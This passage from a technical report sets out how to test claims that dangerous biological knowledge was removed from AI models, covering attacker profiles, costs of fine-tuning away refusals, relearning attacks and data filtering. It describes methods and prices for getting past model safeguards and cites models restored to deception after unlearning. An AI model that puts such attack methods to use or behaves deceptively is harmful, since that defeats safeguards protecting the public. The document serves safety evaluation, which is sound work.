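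METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the method before the release. One of its six most urgent recommendations was that OpenAI state what computing, expertise and data it assumed attackers with few resources would have. OpenAI described its assumed attacker in the published paper. METR also pointed out that the threat model it was asked to consider did not cover a biology start-up that did major retraining and then released the new weights for others to use.

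### What fine-tuning costs in money and skill

The lowest published prices are for removing refusals. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites work that undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B for under 200 dollars. Hosted models have the same weakness if customers can fine-tune them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites an attack through OpenAI's fine-tuning service that used ten examples and cost less than 20 cents. These results concern older models and show the cost of getting past suppression. They don't show what it costs to teach a model knowledge it never learned, although Maiwald and colleagues did that with protein models for only about 80 dollars.

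*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports that renting an H100, a processor widely used for AI training, costs 2.50 to 3 dollars an hour. At 3 dollars, the small group's 10,000 dollars buys about 3,300 hours, enough to run eight processors for 17 days. A million dollars buys about 333,000 hours, enough to run 1,000 processors for two weeks.

Skill is harder to price, and AI agents are making it less of a barrier. Rank and colleagues gave agents a small raw language model, one H100 processor for ten hours and internet access, and asked them to raise the model's score on an exam. The agents received no training data, starter code or suggested method. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 raised a model's score on programming problems from 0% to 37.3%. It found a dataset online and wrote the training program. When its first training session ran out of time, it tried again with less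 data. The agent cost $4.62, and the processor time would have cost up to about $30.

The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, reached an average of 23.2% across seven exams. The untrained models scored 7.5%, and the versions fine-tuned by their own developers scored 51.1%. Progress was fast, since Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, scored only 9.9%. But much of the improvement came from learning how to present an answer, because the untrained models reached 18.1% when the prompt included a few worked examples. On graduate-level science questions with four options, most of the models the agents trained stayed near or below the 25% expected from guessing, so there is little evidence that agents could teach a model new science.

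A relearning attack may require less than that. If unlearning has left the knowledge in the weights, the attacker only has to train the model on related texts, and the agents could already run that kind of training. An attacker also wants just one narrow ability, and the agents sometimes did better than professionals on narrow tasks. One agent trained a Google model to 89% on a test of using software tools, while Google's fine-tuned version scored 67%.

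Other researchers are building the missing expertise into tools. *AutoTrainess* (2026) gives agents reusable instructions, drawn from human experience, for planning, preparing data, training and evaluation. Agents consistently did better on PostTrainBench with these instructions. *TREX* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of agents that handles the whole process, from searching the literature to evaluating the trained model. A profile that assumes an attacker cannot fine-tune a model because they have never done it before is therefore out of date. Testers should assume that every attacker with suitable access has a current AI agent, unless there is evidence that agents would refuse to help with the task.

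### Setting the safety margin

The EDPB doesn't say how large a safety margin should be. For money, an assessor can make the assumption explicit. Suppose that an attacker has a budget $B$ today, that the cost of a given attack halves every $h$ years, and that the claim should hold for $T$ years. The test budget should then be

$$B \times 2^{T/h}$$

If the assumed attacker has a budget of 10,000 dollars, attack costs halve every year and the claim should last two years, the tester should spend 40,000 dollars. If costs halve every six months, the tester should spend 160,000 dollars. Nobody appears to have measured the halving time $h$ for attacks on removal claims, so the assessor has to choose a value and defend it.

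$T$ depends on how the developer releases the model. A developer can retest a hosted model every few months and replace it if a test fails, so $T$ only has to cover the time until the next test. An open-weight model remains available, so $T$ should cover the whole time people are likely to use it.

Assuming a larger budget does not protect against a new method of attack. The EDPB warns that withstanding widely known attacks is evidence of resistance only to those attacks. The assessor should therefore also decide in advance which events would require a reassessment. The ICO tells organisations to reassess data when new attacks or relevant datasets appear, and before they give access to new recipients. For a removal claim, the equivalent events would be a new relearning method, a newly published collection of texts on the subject, and a decision to offer fine-tuning to customers. Once the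 model has been published, the claim can still be corrected but the model cannot be withdrawn, which is a reason to choose a generous margin at the start.

### Motive

The British and European authorities appear to disagree about motive. The ICO's motivated intruder has a reason to identify somebody, such as money, malice, politics or curiosity. The EDPB, however, warns against relying on a lack of motive. Motives are hard to establish and may change, and people may identify somebody by accident or because they are forced to.

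In practice the two approaches mostly agree, because the ICO mainly uses motive as a reason to test harder. It requires a thorough assessment even of data that looks worthless to an intruder. It lets organisations treat some people, such as doctors bound by confidentiality rules, as less likely intruders, but tells them to consider when those people might break the rules. The EDPB also considers what an attacker would gain. The information's value to the attacker offsets the cost of obtaining it, and the assessor should also consider the risks the attacker would run.

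An assessor can assume that somebody wants the dangerous knowledge and set the attacker's budget according to its value. The assumed attackers should include customers of a hosted service, even if they are respectable drug companies, because somebody might take over a customer's account or a customer might restore dangerous knowledge by accident. OpenAI notes that fine-tuning for ordinary science could produce harmful capabilities as a by-product. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* also cites a study in which fine-tuning on harmless data weakened refusals.

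Analysts disagree about how ambitious a malicious attacker is likely to be. An earlier article in CTC Sentinel argued that terrorists have historically preferred technology that is cheap, simple and easy to adapt, which would make a million-dollar training project an unlikely choice. Hadley accepts most of this but argues that an open-weight model now fits that description once somebody else has removed its refusals. The earlier article's argument is a good reason to doubt that a small violent group would carry out the most expensive attack itself, but it doesn't justify leaving that attack out of the test if the group could download the resulting model.

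### Illegal means

*Breyer* and later judgments let an assessor discount means of identification that the law prohibits. Applying this rule mechanically to a removal claim would exclude many of the attackers who matter most, because stealing weights and planning a chemical attack are both crimes.

The EDPB reads the judgments more narrowly, as involving people whom the law effectively restrained. An assessor can generally assume that people obey the law, but evidence of a concrete risk can rebut this assumption. The evidence may show that the authorities don't enforce the prohibition effectively, that somebody could gain more than they lose by breaking it, that the relevant data is poorly protected, or that people have broken the same rule in comparable situations.

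A law against misusing computers is unlikely to do much to deter someone who already intends to commit mass murder. Hadley's organisation has recorded more than 30 real plots or attacks, linked to more than 70 deaths, in which people used AI as an operational assistant. This is evidence that some violent criminals use AI models, but it doesn't show how many would fine-tune or steal one. The assessor should still consider each crime separately, because a person may be willing to break the law but unable to get past a company's security.

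One of the EDPB's examples shows how the risk of illegal access can affect whether data counts as anonymous. A media company wants to share data with a local authority. Identifying the people in it requires privileged information that only the company holds, on servers with outdated security. The data is anonymous for the authority because it will not break into the servers. But criminals abroad might intercept the data and hack the servers, and similar break-ins have happened before. The data is not anonymous for them, so the company decides to improve its security and test again.

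If a developer keeps a copy of the original model after unlearning dangerous knowledge, a thief who can reach the unlearned weights may be able to take the original as well, and would then not need a relearning attack. Testing only the unlearned model would miss this risk, even if the test assumed a well-funded attacker. The developer has to delete the original or protect it at least as well as it would have without the unlearning.

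The EDPB does not treat a contractual ban as a legal prohibition. It accepts contracts only as a complement to technical measures, because the parties can change or ignore them. A licence that forbids using a downloaded model for weapons research should therefore not remove anyone from the list of attackers. Terms of service are more useful on a hosted platform, where the developer can watch for violations and close accounts.

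### Hired and inherited help

In the EDPB's example, a business partner can hire a specialist, so the partner's own lack of skill does not matter. An assessor of a removal claim should likewise ask what skill an attacker could buy. Hiring is riskier for someone planning a crime, because the specialist may refuse or go to the police. An attack that depends on hiring is therefore less likely to succeed, but this is a weak safeguard if the attacker can get a specialist's finished work without asking anyone.

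With open-weight models, they often can. Hadley reports that versions without refusals circulate on the same public sites as the originals. His organisation tested two, which complied with 89% and 100% of requests for help with terrorism. The people who make such versions need not want to hurt anyone. The ICO's list of motives includes wanting to show that an attack is possible, and a researcher or hobbyist with that motive may do the difficult work and publish the result.

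This is why it matters that OpenAI's threat model leaves out the start-up METR described. The start-up would have the money and expertise, and a person with neither could benefit from both by downloading its model.

A model's size is only a partial barrier to attackers. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, far too many for a home computer, but Hadley points out that this stops mattering once someone with the necessary equipment runs an altered version as a service.

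### One strong attacker or several

A developer could test only against the strongest attacker it can imagine, which resembles the EDPB's simplified approach. If that attacker fails, weaker ones should too, so the developer doesn't have to predict who will get the model.

The reasoning works only if the strong attacker tries everything the weaker ones could. A team that spends a million dollars on fine-tuning may not think to ask a question in Hindi, but *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* reports that this was enough to expose supposedly forgotten facts. OpenAI concentrated on reinforcement learning and examined other kinds of training only briefly, for computer security. The strongest profile should therefore include cheap attacks as well as expensive ones.

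If the strongest attacker succeeds, the developer learns little about whether weaker ones would. The knowledge might be available to every user or only to a company with a million dollars, and those cases call for very different responses. Testing several attacker profiles helps the developer tell them apart, and it adds little to the cost because the first three profiles in the table together need only about 1% as much money for computing as the fourth.

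It makes sense to test the cheapest attacks first. If a hosted user can recover the knowledge, the claim is false for every profile that includes such access, and the developer can wait to spend the million dollars until it has fixed the problem. If only the fine-tuning customer succeeds, the developer can stop offering fine-tuning or screen the uploaded examples. If only the well-funded organisation succeeds, the developer of a hosted service with good security may still be able to make a narrower claim. That claim is much harder to defend for open weights, because one such organisation could publish its altered model and give everyone else the recovered knowledge.

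## Testing whether unlearned knowledge can be recovered

The attacks that take the fewest resources don't change the model's weights. If they all fail, that is only weak evidence that the knowledge is gone, so the assessor also has to change the weights and check whether the knowledge comes back.

### Tests that leave the weights alone

The simplest test is to ask the model the same question again, reworded or in another language. A tester who has the weights can also read or alter the model's internal activations while it runs. *The Geometry of Ignorance* (2026) describes four typical tests. The tester puts five examples from the forgotten subject into the prompt, alters the activations as the model begins to answer, runs an automated search for a string of text that makes it answer, or checks whether it still assigns higher probability to the forgotten answers than to others.

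Even if all four fail, another prompt may work. Deeb and Roger mention that RMU withstood many automated attacks, but people broke it with prompts they wrote by hand. They also see little use in tests of probability, which can suggest that a certain text was in the training data but can't show whether the model can still supply a fact.

Tests that read a model's internal activity have a different weakness, because a classifier may find nothing in the activations while the weights still hold the facts. This could happen with RMU, which *Beyond forgetting* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes as adding noise that obscures the model's access to the knowledge.

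### Retraining on some facts to recover others

A relearning attack fine-tunes an unlearned model to see whether the removed knowledge returns. If the attack trains the model on the removed facts themselves, the model will learn them whether or not it knew them before. Some researchers therefore count how many training steps or examples the model needs. Deeb and Roger object that there is no reliable baseline for how quickly a model must relearn the facts to show that they were only hidden. A method that merely slows down fine-tuning would also look like removal.

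Their own test gives the attacker some of the facts and measures whether others come back. The developer chooses a set of independent facts, meaning that somebody who knew all but one of them could not work out the last, and unlearns them all. The attacker receives the unlearned weights and part of the set, called $T$, and trains the model on $T$. The tester then measures accuracy on the remaining, held-out facts, called $V$. Because the attacker never sees $V$, a correct answer should mean that the fact was still in the weights.

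Training on $T$ can help recover $V$ because the same unlearning suppressed both. If the method only disrupts the model's processing whenever a subject comes up, training that undoes the disruption for some facts about the subject may undo it for the others.

The facts have to be independent of one another, which is harder to arrange than it sounds. If one question asks when a bridge opened and another asks for the date of its fiftieth anniversary, an attacker who trains the model on the first has nearly taught it the second. Deeb and Roger had to filter the WMDP benchmark before using it because some of its questions rely on the same information and others test skills rather than facts.

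They ran the test mainly on Llama 3 8B with four datasets:

- the years of major events in the twentieth century;
- questions from the MMLU exam, sorted into subject areas that have little in common;
- the filtered WMDP questions;
- the birth years of people with randomly generated names.

The model had learned the first three kinds of fact in its original training. It could not know the birth years, so Deeb and Roger fine-tuned the model on them before trying to remove them. They divided each dataset into five parts of 157 questions, gave the attacker four parts (628 questions), and held out the fifth. They then repeated the attack with a different part held out.

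They tested three unlearning methods: RMU, gradient difference (which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set), and fine-tuning on wrong answers. They set the strength of each so that accuracy on the subjects the model should keep fell by no more than 5%. The unlearning used plain sentences, while the attack and the final test used multiple-choice questions. For each attack, they made six passes through the attacker's questions, tried six settings and reported the best result.

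RMU and gradient difference lowered accuracy considerably, and training on wrong answers lowered it less. After the attack, accuracy on the held-out facts was close to its original level for all three datasets from the original training. Deeb and Roger express this as a recovery rate:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after the attack}}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after the same attack}}$$

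The original model also goes through the attack because practice with 628 exam questions might improve any model's score. For knowledge from the original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. On the dataset of years, Deeb and Roger made RMU so strong that accuracy on the material the model should have kept dropped to 25%, but the attack still recovered much of what the model was meant to forget.

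The recovery rate for the invented birth years was still high for RMU, but below 35% for the other two methods. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning adds facts in a superficial way that is easy to reverse. Their evidence is a single dataset, but the point matters because popular unlearning benchmarks, such as TOFU with its invented authors, also test the removal of made-up facts that a model learned through fine-tuning. A method that does well on these benchmarks may do much worse on weapons knowledge, which a model learns in its original training.

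Deeb and Roger also tested whether their attack could recover facts they knew were still in the model. They taught a model invented birth years by training only the first half of its layers, until it got 98% right. They then froze those layers and unlearned some of the birth years by changing only the second half. The model's accuracy fell to 35% on the unlearned birth years but was still 82% on the others. The attack quickly raised accuracy on the unlearned birth years to 83%. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that the attack would probably fail if an unlearning method hid each fact in a different part of the model, because undoing one disruption would not undo the rest.

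### Recovery without the forgotten material

Sometimes an attacker can recover unlearned knowledge without any of the forgotten material. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, studied picture classifiers small enough that they could retrain a reference model from scratch. In one experiment the model had learned from 50,000 pictures in ten classes, and they tried to make it forget 500 unusual pictures of aeroplanes. After unlearning, it classified about half of the 500 correctly, roughly as many as the model retrained without them.

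They then trained both models further on the retained pictures only. With several unlearning methods, the unlearned model's accuracy on the forgotten pictures jumped to nearly 100%, while the retrained model's stayed at about 50%. Since both received the same extra training, which included none of the 500 forgotten pictures, the unlearned model must have kept something about them in its weights.

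The forgotten pictures had to be unusual for this to work. A model will still recognise an ordinary picture of an aeroplane it has never seen, so a correct answer isn't evidence that it remembers the picture. Siddiqui and colleagues also found that unlearning methods resisted the attack better when they moved the weights further from their original values, but the most resistant methods also did worst on new pictures. These results concern specific pictures in small classifiers, so they are better evidence of how hidden information can resurface than of how often it does in language models.

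In language models, fine-tuning for an ordinary purpose can have a similar effect. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) reports that unlearned models regained some of the target knowledge when trained on general instructions that did not contain it. They regained more as the share of target material in the training data increased. A customer with no interest in weapons could therefore accidentally undo part of a developer's unlearning.

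The choice of harmless training data can decide the result. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) compares texts on the same topic as the forgotten material with texts that have similar sentence structure. In one comparison, using a model that had gone through 50 steps of gradient ascent, texts on the same topic recovered nothing even after long training, while texts with similar structure restored the forgotten keywords after a few updates. A tester who had picked texts by topic alone would have concluded that the unlearning had worked.

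*Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) gives an even clearer example of a failed attack producing a misleading result. A model was edited to suppress a memorised secret and then attacked in two ways. Training on the secret brought it back within one to three steps, depending on which part of the model had been edited, but training on background text from the same field did not. Over 50 steps of background training, the probability that the edited model would complete the secret stayed below 0.3%, and the probability for a control model that started from random weights stayed below 1.6%. That attack alone gave no sign that the edited model retained more of the secret than the control. But a classifier applied to the edited model's internal activity still got a perfect score, so the information was still there.

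An attacker may be able to recover the knowledge without training the model. People often store weights at lower precision to save memory, and Siddiqui and colleagues cite work showing that this alone can restore unlearned knowledge in language models. One explanation is that unlearning changes each weight so little that the old and new values round to the same number. Siddiqui and colleagues' own image models did not have this weakness. Testing for it takes very little compute, so there is little reason to leave it out.

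### Whether the attack taught the answers

The main objection to relearning attacks is that they may teach the model the knowledge they appear to recover. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, tested this with 2,000 multiple-choice questions they wrote about TOFU's 200 invented authors. They used Phi-1.5, which could not have known the answers because it was released before TOFU existed. After they fine-tuned it on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions, its accuracy on others rose significantly.

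Phi-1.5 had nothing to recover, so the training must have taught it something else that was useful for the test. Feng and colleagues attribute this to spurious correlations, patterns that help a model pick the right option without knowing the fact. For example, correct answers might tend to be longer or more specific. If a tester used such questions to attack an unlearned model, part of the apparent recovery would come from these patterns rather than from recovered knowledge.

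Feng and colleagues make a similar argument about attacks that search for a string of text to put before each question. In one such attack, a string of 100 tokens raised an unlearned model's accuracy on the WMDP biology questions to nearly 55%. With a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, a string of that length can carry

$$100 \times \log_2 32{,}000 \approx 1{,}500 \text{ bits}$$

Choosing one of four options takes two bits, so the answers to 55% of about 1,300 questions take

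$$1{,}300 \times 2 \times 0.55 = 1{,}430 \text{ bits}$$

The string therefore had room for all the answers the model got right, but that does not show that it contained them. The attackers found the string using fewer than ten questions, so most of the answers were not in their data. However, their search also used the original model, which knew the subject, so some information could have leaked into the string that way.

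To show that such leakage is possible, Feng and colleagues trained a small Llama model on the biology questions until it had memorised them, then used it and only seven questions to find a string. When they put this string before the questions, the score of the ordinary version of the same model rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. This is a good reason to distrust strings found using a model that knows the answers. However, some of the improvement may not have been new information, because the ordinary model may have known more than its first score reflected.

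Teaching is a much less plausible explanation for some other results, including one that Feng and colleagues cite. An RMU-treated model scored 29.9% on the biology questions. After training on five samples of material that it was supposed to keep, it scored 62.4%, close to the original model's 64.4%. That is about 410 more correct answers out of 1,273, and five samples of other material could hardly have contained them. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores only 46%, so exam technique is unlikely to explain the whole rise.

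Relearning tests can also miss knowledge that a model still has. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned models that had unlearned from either multiple-choice questions or full texts, and found that relearning usually needed fewer examples when the attacker's data had the same format as the unlearning data. A tester who doesn't know how the developer did the unlearning may therefore choose the wrong format. Feng and colleagues recommend that tests add as little information as possible and cover the ways people will actually use the model, including open-ended answers.

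### Correcting the recovery rate

Held-out facts only partly answer the objection, because Phi-1.5 also improved on questions it had not trained on. The tester also needs to know how well a model that had never learned the facts would do after the same attack. Deeb and Roger measured this for the invented birth years. A model that had never seen any of them reached at most 31.2% after the attack, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. They had no control for the other three datasets, because they would have needed a Llama model trained without those facts.

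Their recovery rate does not remove the effect of exam technique. Because the rate is calculated by dividing by the attacked original model's score, exam technique adds the same gain to the numerator and the denominator, which pushes the rate towards 100%.

Suppose, for example, that a tester attacks three models in the same way. Afterwards the original model gets 70% of the held-out questions right, a reference model that never saw the material gets 35%, and the unlearned model gets 36%. The simple recovery rate is

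$$\frac{36}{70} \approx 51\%$$

This looks as if half the knowledge had come back. But the reference model would have a rate of 50% by the same calculation, although it had nothing to recover. Subtracting its score from both halves gives the recovery above the reference:

$$\frac{36 - 35}{70 - 35} = \frac{1}{35} \approx 3\%$$

With 157 held-out questions, the remaining difference of one percentage point is one or two answers, which could easily be chance.

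The correction changes the reading of Deeb and Roger's two main results in different ways. Take a recovery rate of 88% and assume the same scores of 70% and 35% for the original and reference models. The unlearned model would then have scored 61.6%, and

$$\frac{61.6 - 35}{70 - 35} = 76\%$$

Most of the knowledge would still have come back. The corrected figure would fall below one half only if the reference model scored more than 53%, which seems high for a model that never learned the facts. The finding that current methods mostly hide knowledge learned in the original training is therefore likely to hold.

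For the invented birth years, a rate below 35% may mean almost no recovery. If the original model scored about 98%, as in the experiment with frozen layers, a model that had never seen the birth years would have a rate of 32%. An unlearned model at 35% would have recovered only about 5% above that control.

Some researchers report how much a model's score rises during the attack. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), which uses Deeb and Roger's attack, argues that this is hard to interpret when models start from different levels. For example, a model that went from 20% to 38% would have gained more than one that went from 30% to 45%, but the second would answer more questions correctly after the attack. The paper therefore takes versions that had almost the same accuracy before the attack and compares their accuracy on held-out facts afterwards.

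A developer without a reference model could add questions in the same style about things the model cannot have learned, such as unpublished measurements. If the attack also improves the answers to these questions, the size of that improvement shows roughly how much the attack improves the model's test-taking skill.

### Broken models

A model may resist relearning because unlearning has ruined it. Ataee and Triantafillou applied the same small attack to versions of Llama 3.1 8B that had been unlearned with different methods. The attack trained each version for five passes on 50 documents from the texts used for unlearning. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the WMDP biology questions and on general MMLU subjects. Before any unlearning, the model scored 69.8% on WMDP biology and 65.7% on MMLU.

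| Unlearning method | Biology before attack | Biology after attack | General before attack | General after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 32.9 | 69.4 | 64.7 | 64.6 |
| Negative preference optimisation | 52.9 | 69.4 | 62.9 | 64.7 |
| RSV | 70.5 | 70.5 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 24.7 | 24.7 | 26.8 | 28.7 |

The attack undid almost all of RMU's effect on biology and left general accuracy unchanged, as expected if RMU had suppressed the knowledge and the attack lifted the suppression. Ataee and Triantafillou did not hold out independent facts or attack a reference model, so the 50 documents could have taught the model some of the answers, though they are very unlikely to have taught it hundreds.

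The attack did not raise biology accuracy after unlearning with RSV or gradient ascent. RSV had hardly changed the model, so there was nothing to recover. Gradient ascent had damaged the model so badly that it was close to guessing on every subject, and the attack was too small to repair it. A tester who looked only at the rise in the biology score would rank both methods as more resistant than RMU.

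Gradient ascent had also reduced the general accuracy of another model, Zephyr-7B, to 26.3%, yet the same attack raised its average score on WMDP biology and computer security by 16.5 percentage points. It is hard to tell how much of this rise came from recovered dangerous knowledge, because the attack may also have repaired some of the model's general ability to answer exam questions. Some of the extra correct answers could then have come from better guessing.

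An assessor should therefore report general accuracy before and after every attack. If it stays level while the score on the forgotten subject rises, as with RMU, general repair probably doesn't explain the rise. If both rise together, the assessor needs another comparison, such as with a reference model damaged and repaired in the same way. If the model is still broken after the attack, the assessor can't conclude anything about what its weights contain, because someone with a larger budget might repair it and find the knowledge intact.

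### Checking what the answers contain

Even a real rise in a multiple-choice score may overstate what an attacker gets. In the usual test, a program compares the probabilities the model gives to the four options, so the model never has to write an answer. Feng and colleagues found that an automated search for prompts nearly restored one model's original accuracy when they scored it by the most probable letter, but made little difference when they scored it on answer text.

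A small experiment in 2026 examined the reasoning behind answers recovered from two versions of Llama 3 8B, one unlearned with RMU and the other with a variant of RMU. Changing the models' internal activity, without further training, restored more than half of the biology score they had lost. But when the models explained their newly correct answers, only 40% of the explanations from the RMU version and 47% of those from the variant looked genuine. The other explanations contradicted the chosen option, did not support it or made no sense.

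Even on questions that the two models had answered correctly all along, only about 60% of the explanations looked genuine, so much of the incoherence probably came from the unlearning and not from the attack. The sample was small, and a person had to judge what counted as genuine. Still, the result is a good reason to have subject experts grade written answers without knowing which model wrote them. The experts should also grade answers from the original and reference models, because even a model that hasn't undergone unlearning sometimes gives a bad reason for a right answer.

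When a model chooses the right option and then contradicts itself, how much the contradiction matters depends on the removal claim. Such a model is of limited use to an attacker who has to follow a long explanation. If the claim covers single facts, such as a temperature, the right option may be all the attacker needs. A claim that none of the knowledge can be recovered fails even if only 40% of the recovered answers are sound.

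### What a failed attack supports

The result of a relearning attack can change abruptly when the attack uses slightly more examples. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) describes a model that had unlearned a form of deception, which is a behaviour rather than knowledge. After an attack with ten examples, the model was deceptive in 2.2% of cases in one run and 3.3% in another, so a tester who stopped there would have passed it. After an attack with 25 examples, it was deceptive in 88.3% of cases.

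*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) shows the same sensitivity for dangerous knowledge. Zephyr-7B scored 26% on the WMDP biology questions after unlearning by negative preference optimisation. Three passes of relearning raised this to 51%. In a separate test, training on 60 examples raised the score to 63%, about what Zephyr-7B scores without unlearning. A version that the researchers had hardened against fine-tuning scored 36% after training on 60 examples. The examples came from the material the model was meant to forget, so some of the rise may have come from learning it anew, but both versions had the same opportunity to learn from them.

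Several other methods from 2026 also reduce recovery, including those in *Not All Change Is Damage* and *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*. These results are encouraging, but developers usually choose the attacks they test their own defences against, and earlier defences have done worse when other researchers tested them. Deeb and Roger attacked a model that its developers had hardened with a method called RepNoise. After trying many more settings than usual, they reached the same accuracy as when they fine-tuned the original model. Another method, TAR, was designed to resist fine-tuning, and its developers tested it on language models. When Siddiqui and colleagues tried it on image models, it gave no extra protection.

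The tester should therefore base the test's budget on the attacker profile, and use all of it if early attempts fail. Most of the successful attacks described here needed few resources. A customer who may fine-tune a hosted model could obtain fifty documents or a few hundred questions, and so could anyone who has downloaded the weights. By analogy with data protection law, these attacks are means reasonably likely to be used by both. A developer that wants to discount them would need a specific reason, such as evidence that the attacker could not get suitable texts.

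Within that budget, the tester should vary the training data as well as the amount of training. The experiments above suggest trying some of the removed facts, other texts on the subject, texts with a similar sentence structure, and ordinary instructions, in more than one format. The tester should decide how to choose among the settings before seeing the results. The tester should also run each attack on the reference model, with the same number of attempts, because reporting the best of many attempts slightly inflates every score.

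A tester can also check whether the attack is strong enough to find hidden knowledge by adapting Deeb and Roger's experiment with frozen layers. The tester teaches a copy of the model some invented facts, suppresses them in a way that is known to leave them in the weights, and runs the planned attack. If the attack doesn't recover the invented facts, its failure to recover the real ones is very weak evidence that they were removed. If it does recover them, a failure on the real facts is better evidence, but only that they weren't hidden in the same way. Facts added by fine-tuning may also behave differently from facts learned in the original training.

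## Testing models trained on filtered data

Data filtering supports a stronger removal claim than unlearning, because there should be nothing to recover from a model that never learned the material. The developer in effect claims to have trained a model without the material, which is the kind of reference model that assessors of unlearning usually lack. An attack on such a model can still succeed, but the assessor has to find out why. If the model correctly answers questions about material that the attack did not cover, the filter probably missed something. If the attack itself taught the model the answers, the claim may be true, and the important question is how much effort the teaching took.

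### Models trained from scratch

The most thorough public test is *Deep Ignorance*, which O'Brien and colleagues released in 2025 and presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. One model got the unfiltered text, and the others got filtered versions of it. The rest of the set-up was the same, so filtering is the most likely reason for any large difference between them. Few outside researchers could afford to repeat this, because the project's computing contract cost $476,000.

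The researchers made the filter's list of terms by using another language model to pick out technical terms from papers on risky biology. They kept 6,178 terms that were much less common in ordinary biology papers. The strict filter used this list alone, and the milder one added a classifier in the final phase of training. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

O'Brien and colleagues also made the WMDP biology test harder to pass by guessing. They removed 405 of the 1,273 questions because three other models had all answered them correctly from the options alone. In a second version of the test, the model is not shown the options together, and a program checks which answer the model gives the highest probability. The figures are percentages of correct answers, and guessing would score about 25% on the first two tests.

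| Test | Unfiltered | Strict filter | Milder filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, 868 questions that are harder to guess | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
| Biology, 1,076 questions without visible options | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| MMLU, all subjects | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1 | 55.5 | 57.9 |

When the answer options were hidden, the filtered models did little or no better than guessing. With the options shown, the model with the milder filter got about 78 more questions right than expected from guessing. Those extra correct answers could come from exam technique, ordinary biology or documents that the filter missed, and the scores don't distinguish between these sources. O'Brien and colleagues also gave the unfiltered model and the one with the milder filter extra practice on multiple-choice questions. Both improved by about two percentage points, so unfamiliarity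 with exams does not explain the gap between the models.

The unfiltered model did not have much knowledge either. Its training stopped once it answered about half of the original WMDP biology questions correctly, so the experiment shows that filtering can keep a modest amount of knowledge out of a fairly weak model.

### Fine-tuning on 300 million tokens

O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on WMDP's collection of 24,453 papers on risky biology. The longest attack ran for 10,000 steps and used about 300 million tokens, counting repeats. All the models improved, but the filtered ones still scored below the unfiltered model. Circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a trained model's activations on dangerous text, failed after a small part of the same attack.

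In their blog post, O'Brien and colleagues call this "tamper-resistance rather than tamper-robustness". They hope filtering is enough against attackers who have few good texts, but don't expect it to withstand unlimited training on them. Casper therefore went beyond the results by saying in the University of Oxford announcement that the model had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities.

The papers used in the attack include the sources of the WMDP questions, so the attack may have taught the models the answers. The attack is therefore a demanding test of how easily someone could add the knowledge, but a poor test of whether the filter missed anything. An assessor could check for missed material with Deeb and Roger's held-out facts, plus control questions about things the model cannot have seen. If the attack improved answers about the held-out facts much more than answers to the control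 questions, the model had probably learned some of the excluded material before the attack.

O'Brien and colleagues also trained their filtered model on documents that the filter had removed, an attack that OpenAI left out of its study of gpt-oss. They used 80,000 removed documents that their classifier had rated most dangerous. Training on these raised the scores less than training on the same number of tokens from the WMDP papers. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with all the removed documents might do better.

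### What the attacker has to bring

Ten thousand steps sounds like a lot of work, but the computing is cheap. O'Brien and colleagues report that their training used about 8.32 operations per weight per token, and that each H100 processor managed $5.58 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second. At that speed, the whole attack would take one processor

$$\frac{8.32 \times (6.86 \times 10^9) \times (3.05 \times 10^8)}{5.58 \times 10^{14}} \approx 31{,}000 \text{ seconds}$$

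or a little under nine hours. At 3 dollars an hour, that costs about 26 dollars. An attacker with a less efficient set-up might pay several times as much and still spend far less than the 1,000 dollars assumed for a customer who fine-tunes a hosted model. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more.

The legal question about additional information fits filtering well because the texts are harder to get. A filtered model lacks the knowledge, so the attacker has to supply it, and the assessor has to ask who could realistically do so.

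O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a good collection of texts might cost tens of thousands of dollars and require substantial help from experts. They base this on the more than 200,000 dollars spent on WMDP, but that figure includes writing the questions. The papers came from PubMed, a public index of medical research, so much of the work was choosing them. A filter can do some of the choosing. O'Brien and colleagues' filter took about a day and a half on 80 H100 processors, which would cost around 8,600 dollars to rent for that time. Somebody with a similar filter could run it on a public collection of web text and keep what the developer removed. The rental cost would just fit within the 10,000-dollar computing budget assumed for a small skilled group.

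The barrier therefore depends on the subject. An attacker who wants to teach a model published virology can probably find enough text to train it on. If the claim covers procedures that few laboratories have written down, finding the texts could be the hardest part of the attack. An assessor should record the time and expert help needed to collect the texts as carefully as the number of training steps.

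### Putting the text in the prompt

An attacker who has the right text may not need to train the model. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of papers on risky biology. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert but trivial for anyone with the abstract. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstract, but nearly as well as the unfiltered model when the prompt included it.

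Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model stopped it from using the abstract, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that both fine-tuned the model and put the abstract in the prompt.

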